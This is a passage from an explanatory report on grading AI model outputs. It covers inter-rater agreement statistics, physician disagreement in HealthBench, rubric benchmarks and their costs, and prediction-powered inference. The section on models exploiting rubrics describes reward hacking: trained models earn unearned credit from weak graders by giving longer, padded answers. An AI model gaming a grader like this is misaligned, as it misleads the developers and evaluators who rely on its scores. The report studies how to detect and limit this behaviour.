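|---|---|---|
| Doctor A passes | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor A fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers, so raw agreement is 80%. Each doctor passes 80% of the answers. If they gave out those verdicts at random, both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They would therefore agree 68% of the time by chance. Kappa is their improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

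kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each doctor had passed only half the answers and they had still agreed on 80 of the 100, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Kappa is therefore lower when one verdict is much more common, even if the graders disagree just as often.

Kappa is hard to compare across studies because it depends on how often graders give each verdict, as well as how often they agree. For *AfriEconQA* (2026), a benchmark about World Bank economic reports, three evaluators checked 200 questions and answers. Any two of them agreed 88% of the time, but 92% of all their verdicts were "correct", so kappa works out at only about 0.2. The paper instead reports a value of 0.88 for Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to a dominant verdict. In *Historical Backtesting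 for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, human readers gave the same label only 41 to 44% of the time, yet kappa was 0.17, almost as high as for *AfriEconQA*. To interpret either kappa, a reader needs the raw agreement and the frequency of each verdict.

### What physicians disagree about

Some of the best evidence on expert disagreement comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which physicians judge whether a model's answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", this gives a kappa of just under 0.4, close to the kappa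 in the invented example.

The study used a statistical model that treats each verdict as a sum:

verdict = average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + everything else

It then estimated how much each part contributed to the variance, the spread of the verdicts around their average. Physicians accounted for 2.4%, criteria for 15.8%, and everything else, which is specific to the individual case, for 81.8%.

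Some of that last share, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe as noise, must be real differences in quality between answers. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two. Disagreement on 22% of yes-or-no cases corresponds to a variance of about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. So roughly 60 of the 82 percentage points come from disagreement about the same case, and the rest from differences between cases.

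Stricter selection of physicians would do little to reduce disagreement, because the physicians were about equally lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Better wording of the criteria wouldn't help much either, because the criterion being applied explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. OpenAI had already selected these physicians, and physicians had already agreed on the criteria, so the results don't show that initial selection and instructions are useless.

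Missing information made a bigger difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant context or was unclear, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect of missing information modest because it explains only about 3% of the variance. But if filling the gaps brought the rate for unclear cases down to 13.2%, overall disagreement in this part of the data would fall from about 19% to 13%. This estimate assumes that the gaps cause the disagreement. Some of these conversations also leave information out deliberately, to test whether a model asks for it.

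Disagreement was highest for middling answers. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases when the answer had a pass rate above 94%, but on 38.5% when the pass rate was below half. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since almost everyone passing an answer means few can disagree about it. A weaker version of the pattern remained when the study excluded the verdict in question from the pass rate. The same pattern may explain why GDPval's graders agreed less about the better models, whose work was closer to a professional's.

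### How many gradings a comparison needs

Suppose one model beats a human expert's work 55% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. To detect the difference reliably, evaluators need enough gradings that luck is unlikely to hide it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number. In the simplest case, where every grading is independent, it is

gradings per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of A + variance of B) ÷ gap²

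The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which statisticians call 80% power. A verdict that could go either way has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a gap of five percentage points, the result is

7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 gradings per model

Testing a single model against a fixed 50% takes half as many gradings, about 785, because only the model's result is uncertain. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of gradings needed. The hours below are calculated from GDPval's figure of 109 minutes for a first grading.

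| Gap in win rate | Gradings per model | Expert hours per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 710 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,850 |
| 2.5 points | 6,280 | 11,400 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 71,300 |

Grading mistakes increase the number of gradings needed because they make models look more alike. If each grader gives the wrong verdict at random 12% of the time, two graders disagree on about 21% of outputs, which is close to the rate in HealthBench. A true gap of five points between models then appears as 3.8 points, and detecting it takes about 2,700 gradings per model instead of 1,570.

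### More tasks or more graders?

GDPval's 1,980 gradings per model look like more than enough to detect a five-point gap, but they aren't independent. If a task happens to suit a model, all nine of its gradings are likely to come out well. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how similar gradings of the same task are. At 0, nine gradings of one task are as informative as single gradings of nine tasks. At 1, eight of the nine add nothing. Survey researchers use the ICC to calculate a design effect, the factor by which repetition reduces the value of a sample:

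design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of gradings per task. If the ICC were 0.3, nine gradings per task would give a design effect of 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and the 1,980 gradings would be worth about 580 independent ones. That would be enough to detect a gap of about eight points between two models, but not one of five. GDPval's real ICC may be higher or lower, though HealthBench's figures imply nearly 0.4 for two verdicts on the same case.

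The same number of gradings is worth much more if it covers more tasks:

| Tasks | Gradings per task | Total gradings | Worth in independent gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 9 | 1,980 | 580 |
| 660 | 3 | 1,980 | 1,240 |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 | 1,980 |

With an ICC of 0.3, 220 tasks could not provide more information than about 730 independent gradings, however many graders scored them. Writing another 440 tasks would take over 3,000 hours at GDPval's average of seven hours per task, not counting reviews, but evaluators could reuse them for every later model. OpenAI had 1,320 tasks, and grading one output for each task once would have provided more than twice as much information as grading 220 nine times, with a third fewer gradings. A random subset would still need a second grader to measure how much graders disagree.

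In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a fixed number of gradings, a model's average score is most precise when every grading is of a different item. They also prove that a comparison between two models is most precise when both do the same items, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. For example, if the verdicts on two models had a correlation of 0.3 across items, the comparison would need about 1,100 gradings per model by Miller's formula, rather than 1,570.

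Adding graders per task is more useful than adding tasks when the goal is to check a model grader against experts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed total number of ratings, as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible. In that work, a model scores well by matching the human ratings, which are an unreliable standard if each item has only a few. Extra tasks are more useful for measuring how good a model's work is.

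The graders' own habits also make gradings less independent. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on real ratings of offensive comments, in which the same people had rated batches of comments. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Only 2.4% of the variance comes from HealthBench's physicians, but by the same formula, the design effect is about 1.3 if each physician does 15 gradings and about 8 if each does 300. Most of this effect cancels out when the same people grade both models, but not when new graders assess next year's model.

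### Mistakes or different standards?

The calculations so far treat disagreement as error, which goes away if evaluators average enough verdicts. But experts may also disagree because they have different ideas of what makes an answer good.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue for this second reading in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*. After a 90-minute training session, three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The ICC for a single rater, here the share of variance that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD.

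Unlike in HealthBench, scores depended heavily on who was grading. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 for making the AI's limits clear, including nearly all of those that a colleague gave a 4. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks is right. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the response didn't present itself as therapy and suggested professional help.

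The form of the question probably explains much of the contrast with HealthBench. A yes-or-no criterion such as "tells the user that it is an AI" would have removed most of this disagreement. But someone would still have to decide whether a good response needs that reminder, so the disagreement would move from the graders to the people who write the criteria.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would resolve such differences. That is plausible for this factor, but three people and one training session are weak evidence for the other seven. The best way to tell mistakes from different standards is to have experts grade the same answer again some weeks later. If they contradict themselves, at least part of the disagreement is error, but if they each repeat their original verdicts, they probably have different standards. Neither study did this. Error can evidently be large even among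 specialists. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline diagnosis, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

Two experts with the same standards can also disagree because they have different patients in mind, a cause that fits neither reading. One of the psychiatrists said that rating a response meant imagining who would receive it, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. This is consistent with HealthBench's finding about missing context. A fuller description of the patient would help.

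If graders disagree because of error, a single average score is the right summary, and it gets more accurate as gradings accumulate. If they disagree because they hold different standards, more gradings still make the average more precise, but it depends on the mix of standards on the panel. Suppose psychiatrists who put safety first give model X a 4 and model Y a 3, while those who care most about keeping the patient engaged give X a 2 and Y a 4. X gets the higher average if three-quarters of the panel put safety first, and Y does if only a quarter do, no matter how large the panel is.

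Evaluators can report more than an average. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low agreement. In one set of 400 messages describing code changes, six raters' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for nearly half of the messages. An overall figure would hide this. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses the majority's label when people mostly agree on a question and the full spread of labels otherwise. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their approach before they start, so that evaluators can report scores for each approach.

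A separate score for each approach is more informative but requires more gradings. Each group of experts must provide enough for its own comparison, so two groups need about 3,140 gradings per model to detect the same five-point gap.

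## Can a written rubric let a model do the grading?

Expert grading is slow partly because each grader has to work out what a good answer needs before judging whether the model's answer has it. If experts write those requirements into a rubric once, a model grader can check every new answer against it.

### How criteria become a score

An expert in the field writes the criteria for a task and gives each one points according to its importance. Criteria that describe mistakes get negative points. The model grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the points. To check the grader, experts mark some of the same answers, and the evaluators measure how often the model and the experts agree.

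The usual formula is

score = points for all the criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure medicine, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +7 | Yes |
| Asks which medicine the user takes | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
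| Recommends more than the maximum daily dose | −6 | Yes |

The answer scores (7 + 3 − 6) ÷ (7 + 5 + 3) = 4/15, or about 27%. Without the dangerous advice about the dose, it would have scored 67%.

Other formulas give different results for the same verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that awards points for each mistake an answer avoids and divides by the total points, ignoring minus signs. By that formula, the ibuprofen answer scores 10/21, or 48%. A blank answer scores 6/21, or 29%, because it gives no dangerous advice, whereas the first formula gives it zero. Scores of 60% on two rubric benchmarks are therefore hardly comparable if the benchmarks use different formulas.

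Model graders can also misapply reversed criteria, such as one in HealthBench that is met only if the answer contains no follow-up questions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) applied this criterion to an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the answer failed, but then marked the criterion as met.

### What HealthBench and PaperBench took to build

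OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 grading criteria, or about ten per conversation. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, sends the model grader one criterion and the whole conversation in each request.

Grading with a model is very cheap. Han and Kim sent 129,770 grading requests to a panel of five models, which took about a day and cost $237. At that average price, grading one model on all of HealthBench would cost roughly $90. A physician who spent one minute on each criterion would need 800 hours to do the same grading.

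Evaluators can check a model grader against the same physicians' verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed. A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with 77% of those verdicts, so evaluators use macro F1 instead of raw agreement. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The F1 for "met" is high only if the physicians usually agree when the grader marks a criterion as met, and the grader usually agrees when the physicians do. A grader that marks everything as met gets a macro F1 of 0.44, and random guessing gets about 0.5.

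Han and Kim's panel reached a macro F1 of 0.68 against the physicians' majority judgment, with most of its models at their lowest reasoning settings. Stronger graders do better, with Mahmoud and colleagues reporting between 0.79 and 0.81 for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on medical and scientific criteria, which is close to the level of agreement between human graders. Graders may not be able to improve much on HealthBench, given how often its physicians disagreed.

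*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has far more detailed rubrics. It tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, without seeing the original code. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, an average of 416 per paper. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the replication as a whole, branches into the paper's main results, and keeps dividing until it reaches criteria that an expert who knows the paper could check in under 15 minutes. Some criteria are about whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's.

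Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 2 and a side experiment with weight 1. An agent meets two of the main experiment's three equally weighted criteria and none of the side experiment's. The main experiment scores 2/3, the side experiment scores 0, and the replication scores (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3 = 4/9, or 44%.

Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's original authors. Each rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and the team found it hard to train other people to write good enough rubrics.

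Grading one replication by hand took tens of hours, even with the rubric. The main experiment produced 360 replications, with six models attempting each of 20 papers three times. At 30 hours each, grading them would have taken 10,800 expert hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. The model grader, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, cost about $66 per replication, or about $24,000 for all 360. It marks each criterion separately after reading the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files of the agent's code.

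Starace and colleagues checked this grader on a fairly small sample. They graded partial replications of five papers by hand, and o3-mini reached a macro F1 of 0.83 against their verdicts. A grader based on o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830 per replication, while GPT-4o-mini cost $8 and reached 0.59. These models are old, and a current one would probably be cheaper and more accurate.

### Making rubrics cheaper to write

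*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Chinese legal benchmark, reports its costs in unusual detail. Three legal experts worked on each task in turn, writing a reference answer and then the criteria. Each criterion covers only one requirement, has a yes-or-no answer, and is worth between −10 and 10 points. The expert-written material for 872 tasks cost about $154,000, or $177 per task. The final benchmark has 649 tasks and 12,337 criteria.

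Some tasks were removed after an automatic check on their rubrics. Three Qwen models of different sizes answered every question, and a rubric was flagged as possibly defective if a smaller model outscored a larger one or the scores were too close together. An AI tool looked for defects and proposed repairs, which the experts reviewed. Tasks that still didn't separate the models were removed. This method finds bad criteria without much expert time, but it assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It also makes the benchmark look better at separating models than the experts' original work was.

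Three legal experts then scored six models' answers to 50 of the questions, and the model grader, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. The experts' verdicts may not be a very strong standard, though. Chen and colleagues paid about $221 for the whole exercise, which covered 900 scored answers:

50 questions × 6 models × 3 experts = 900

That is about 25 cents per answer, with an average of 19 criteria for each. At $30 an hour, 25 cents pays for 30 seconds of work, so the experts either earned very little or worked extremely fast.

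ByteDance's XpertBench saves expert time by having models draft the grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first draft from the task and an expert's reference answer (Liu, Ma and colleagues, *Xpertbench*, 2026). Experts then revised the draft and set the weights, and at least one other expert reviewed the result. The benchmark has 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law and education, most of them with 15 to 40 criteria.

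XpertBench also gives its model grader a worked example for each task. Experts mark GPT-5's answer against the rubric and explain each verdict, and senior experts check their work. The model grader receives all of this before grading another model's answer to the same task. The grader's rate of agreement with experts exceeded its rate of disagreement by 52 percentage points, which means it agreed 76% of the time if every comparison counted as one or the other. But marking the examples took so much expert labor that ByteDance did it for only 245 tasks, or 18% of the total, and the main results cover only those tasks.

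| Benchmark | Average criteria per task | Who wrote the criteria | Model grader's agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | About 10 | Physicians | Macro F1 of 0.68 for Han and Kim's panel |
| PaperBench | 416 | Researchers and the papers' authors | Macro F1 of 0.83 |
| LexRubric | 19 | Legal experts, with AI repairs | 79%, kappa of 0.59 |
| XpertBench | 17 | Models, then experts | Agreement minus disagreement of 52% |

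The last column shows that model graders perform well above chance on all four benchmarks but still disagree with experts on a substantial share of verdicts. It can't be used to rank the graders because the measures and tasks differ.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used models instead of experts to write the rubrics. They needed thousands of tasks to train a model to plan research. A model read a published paper, described the problem the paper addressed, and wrote 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model kept the best ten. This produced 6,872 training tasks in machine learning alone. Writing that many by hand would have cost about $1.2 million at LexRubric's $177 per task.

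A fairly weak model can write usable criteria this way because it is given the paper, including the solution. Machine learning experts later spent 225 hours checking the criteria and approved 84% of them. The method needs an existing solution, so it can't produce a rubric for research that nobody has done.

A rubric can also include the authors' choices as requirements. In one task, the model has to plan a system that improves the instructions AI models get for using software tools. One criterion requires the plan to use trial and error, which the task description doesn't mention. A good plan that took another approach would lose the point, much as a good patch fails in SWE-bench Verified if it gives a function the wrong name.

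### When a rubric saves expert time

Rubrics take a lot of expert time up front but very little for each model graded. Having experts grade each of GDPval's 220 published tasks once would take about 400 hours per model. Suppose, for illustration, that writing and reviewing a rubric takes six expert hours per task, and that experts grade a tenth of each model's answers to check the model grader. Creating the rubrics would then take 1,320 hours once, and the checks would take about 40 hours per model.

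| Models graded | Expert hours without rubrics | Expert hours with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,360 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,480 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 1,720 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 2,120 |

The rubrics start to save time with the fourth model. A laboratory that tests a new version every few days during development would reach that point quickly. An outside group that tests only three models for a paper would spend less time grading by hand.

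Rubrics shorten the calendar time even for the first model, because experts can write them before the model exists. Once it does, the only expert work left is the 40-hour check, which ten people could finish in a day.

These savings end once models meet nearly all the criteria or the best models score about the same, because experts then have to write new tasks with new rubrics. LexRubric has nearly reached the second point. Its top two models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, scored 75.21% and 75.12%, and the difference could easily be chance. Separating them would take more questions, at $177 each, rather than cheaper grading.

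Rubrics also go out of date while their tasks are still useful. One LexRubric criterion awards points for citing Article 456 of China's Civil Code and would need correcting if the law changed. A rubric can also miss mistakes that its authors didn't think to list because models weren't making them at the time.

Evaluators also have to keep checking the model grader against experts. GDPval's model grader agreed less with experts about stronger models, so a grader that matched experts on last year's answers may not match them on this year's. Replacing the grader can also change the scores. When Inspect Evals reran the hardest HealthBench questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, compared with 2% in OpenAI's original study. The rerun used only 250 of the 1,000 questions, so the grader may not explain the whole difference. Still, scores for a new model and an old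 one are comparable only if the same grader produced both.

### Do more elaborate graders agree better with experts?

The evidence is surprisingly weak that a model grader does better with a more detailed rubric, clearer wording or smaller questions.

Dev and colleagues at RAND compared five kinds of model grader on four sets of answers that experts had already scored. The simplest kind gets the experts' scoring guide and the answer in a single prompt and returns a single score. The other four are more elaborate. For instance, one has a model rewrite the guide first, and another has a model split the guide into smaller weighted criteria, then scores the answer on each one separately.

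The single prompt, the simplest method, did best overall. On a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's scores were off by an average of 9.8% of the scale with the single prompt, 23.5% with the split criteria and 43.6% with the rewritten guide. On student essays, splitting the guide made all five models less accurate, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1.

These results don't show that benchmarks like HealthBench are flawed, because a model split the scoring guides in these tests, whereas HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. The closest comparison in the RAND study is a biology test where experts had listed up to 22 items that each answer should contain. Checking the items one at a time helped the three smaller models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose average error fell from 26% to 16%, but slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only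 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. All five models are old, and current ones may not need the help.

RAND also found that GPT-4.1 with a single prompt was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and more than a thousand times cheaper. Three administrative assistants graded the essays, and three research assistants graded the biology. The result is a good reason not to hire non-experts as graders, but it doesn't show that the model could replace the experts whose scores were the standard for accuracy.

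Han and Kim tested whether clearer wording helps. Their method was meant to improve a rubric without experts. Five models graded some answers, a program found the criteria on which they disagreed most, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those criteria to make them clearer. As a control, Opus also rewrote the same number of other criteria, chosen at random.

They tried this on news summaries, HealthBench and casual dialogues. On the summaries, agreement among the model graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria had almost no effect, so the method found the criteria that were causing disagreement. But the model graders didn't agree any more closely with the human experts. On HealthBench and the dialogues, the method didn't clearly improve agreement among the model graders or with the experts.

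The likely explanation is that when a criterion has two possible readings, the rewriting model has to pick one and can't tell from the model graders' verdicts which one the experts meant. If it picks the wrong one, all the graders will now agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among models to find unclear criteria, then using a small number of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

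The experiment has limits, since only five of HealthBench's 34 recurring criteria were rewritten and three of the five graders were Claude models, like the model that did the rewriting. Still, it is a good reason not to treat agreement among model graders as evidence that they are right. In LexRubric, replacing the grader with one of three other models left the order of more than 98% of model pairs unchanged, but the grader ordered only 90% of pairs the same way as the legal experts did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers 18 models and the second only six, but agreement with the experts matters more.

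### Rewarding answers that include everything

A rubric that adds up points favors long answers, because each additional fact or warning might meet another criterion and loses points only if a negative criterion covers it.

Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from a large collection of medical and scientific rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the grader to check whether something is true, or that penalize unwanted content, accounted for 8.6%. The collection's rubrics are largely machine-made, but HealthBench, whose criteria came from physicians, has a milder version of the same imbalance, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

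Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13% on HealthBench, while OpenAI's o3 scored 60%. The model's answers may well have been better, but the rubric may also explain part of the gap. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, and a busy doctor who writes three sensible sentences will miss most of those. The score doesn't show whether a patient would be better off with the longer answer.

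### Models that learn to exploit a rubric

The preference for long answers becomes a bigger problem when developers also use rubrics in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Over thousands of repetitions, the model learns whatever raises the score, including tricks that exploit the grader's mistakes.

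Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the improvement is real. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same answers against them. If all three marked a criterion as unmet, they counted the new credit as a mistake.

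With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of credits that were mistaken rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. In about a third of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, such as naming a drug's side effect without saying what to do about it. In another third, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. In most of the rest, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Both graders made these kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes overall.

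A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. The three frontier models compared a model's answers from before and after it was trained in medicine with the stronger grader. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost almost three for conciseness and nearly one for factual accuracy.

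Models made these judgments, and each setup had only one training run. The best evidence from human judges is more encouraging. Goel and colleagues also trained their research planner on rubrics, and in the same 225 hours of checking, machine learning experts preferred its plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. Two precautions may explain the difference. In early tests, training made the plans much longer, so Goel and colleagues set a strict length limit and penalized longer plans. Their grader also gave credit for a criterion only if that part of the plan met seven general requirements, such as having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, but both precautions are easy to adopt.

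Others have tried to make the rubrics harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them for easy points. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tracked real quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model on scientific questions peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini stayed high. With half the criteria left out, Sonnet's scores peaked at 69.8% and then fell by 16.4 points.

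Dropout therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Stopping training at the peak would have given a much better model, if the developer knew when the peak was. Occasional checks with an expensive grader can find the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model absorbs what the rubric rewards, its answers with and without the rubric become more alike. In all four of their main training runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the three frontier models' scores.

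Two other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (October 2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training starts. *MetaRubric* (October 2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while trying to keep what the original rubric was meant to require. Both methods still need someone to decide what a good answer is.

All of this affects evaluation even if a developer never trains on the test. Yang and colleagues trained a model on one set of medical rubrics and tested it on the hardest HealthBench questions, which it hadn't seen. The model's score climbed to 72% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but with Sonnet it peaked at 31% and then declined. Tricks learned from one rubric evidently work on another, perhaps because many rubrics contain similar criteria, such as being well organized.

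GPT-4o-mini is also the default grader in Inspect Evals' version of HealthBench. Inspect Evals compared several graders with the physicians' verdicts and kept the cheap one because it found no significant difference between the graders. But those verdicts are on a fixed set of old answers, written by models that had not trained against this grader, so the comparison can't detect a model that has learned to fool the grader. To detect that, experts have to grade fresh answers from the new model.

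## How far can statistics stretch a few expert grades?

Experts have to grade some of each new model's answers to check the model grader, and evaluators can use the same grades to correct it. Suppose a model has written 2,100 answers and experts have time to grade only 100. The experts' average on a random 100 is unbiased but noisy, because a different 100 would give a different average. The model grader can score all 2,100, so its average has little noise. But its scores may be too high or too low on average, and grading more answers won't fix that.

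Prediction-powered inference combines a few expert labels with many model grades to produce an unbiased estimate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2023, five years after other researchers had proposed an essentially equivalent method for automatic text metrics.

### Correcting the grader's average

If *Y* is an expert's grade and *F* is the model grader's, the simplest estimate of the average expert grade is

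estimate = average of *F* on the unlabeled answers + average of (*Y* − *F*) on the labeled answers

The first average is precise but biased, and the second measures the bias. If experts grade a random sample, the two *F* terms cancel on average and leave only *Y*, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the grader is.

Suppose the 100 labeled answers come out like this:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
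|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Experts fail | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The grader is too generous by 18 points. It passes 64% of the other 2,000 answers, so the estimate is

0.64 + (0.50 − 0.68) = 0.46

This is lower than the experts' own 50%. The grader passed 68% of the labeled answers but only 64% of the rest, which suggests the labeled answers happened to be slightly better than average.

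Taking off the full four points is probably too much, though. The grader disagreed with the experts on 22 of the 100 answers, so its opinion that the labeled answers were better is only partly reliable. A weight, λ, controls how much that opinion counts:

estimate = average of *Y* + λ × (average of *F* on the unlabeled answers − average of *F* on the labeled answers)

With λ = 0, the grader has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the first formula again. The most precise estimate uses

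λ = covariance of *Y* and *F* ÷ (variance of *F* × (1 + *L* ÷ *U*))

where *L* is the number of labeled answers, *U* is the number of unlabeled ones, and the covariance measures how much the two grades rise and fall together. In the example, λ is about 0.61. The table gives each estimate with its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from luck.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
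|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 64% | 1.1 points, plus an unknown bias |
| Experts alone | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 46% | 4.5 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.61 | 47.6% | 4.1 points |

With a worse grader, λ = 1 could give a larger standard error than the expert grades alone. The best λ never does, because it shrinks to zero when the grader is useless. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the best λ from the labels, and that estimate is unreliable when there are few labels.

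### The squared-correlation rule

With the best λ and an unlimited supply of unlabeled answers, the saving follows a simple rule:

share of expert labels saved = (correlation between *Y* and *F*)²

A correlation of 0 means that a straight-line fit to the grader's scores doesn't help predict the experts' scores, and 1 means that it predicts them perfectly. In the example the correlation is 0.6, so the method needs 36% fewer expert labels for the same precision, or 64 instead of 100.

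The rule holds because the squared correlation is the share of the variance in expert grades that the grader can predict. Grading a huge number of answers with the model removes the luck in that share. Only more expert labels can reduce the luck in the rest. Squaring also means that mediocre graders save very little:

| Correlation | Expert labels saved | 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
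| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 119 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 156 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

If the supply of unlabeled answers is limited, the saving is smaller:

share saved = *U* ÷ (*L* + *U*) × correlation²

With 100 labeled answers, the saving is 34% instead of 36% if there are 2,000 unlabeled answers, and 18% if there are only 100. The number of unlabeled answers can matter for expert-written benchmarks, because somebody has to write the tasks for those answers too. If experts graded one answer to each of GDPval's 220 published tasks and a model grader scored answers to the other 1,100 tasks, a correlation of 0.6 would save 30%.

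Disagreement among experts also limits how many expert labels a grader can save. No grader can fully predict one expert's verdict if a second expert would often give a different one. The largest share of labels a grader can save equals the intraclass correlation between experts, which is nearly 0.4 for HealthBench's physicians. Even a grader that predicted exactly what share of those physicians would pass each answer would therefore save at most about 40% of the labels.

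Saving expert hours also reduces the total wait by a smaller percentage than it reduces grading time. In the earlier estimate for GDPval's smallest panel, 36% fewer gradings would cut the wait from 5.7 weeks to 4.7, because recruiting and training the graders would still take three weeks.

### What automatic metrics save in translation

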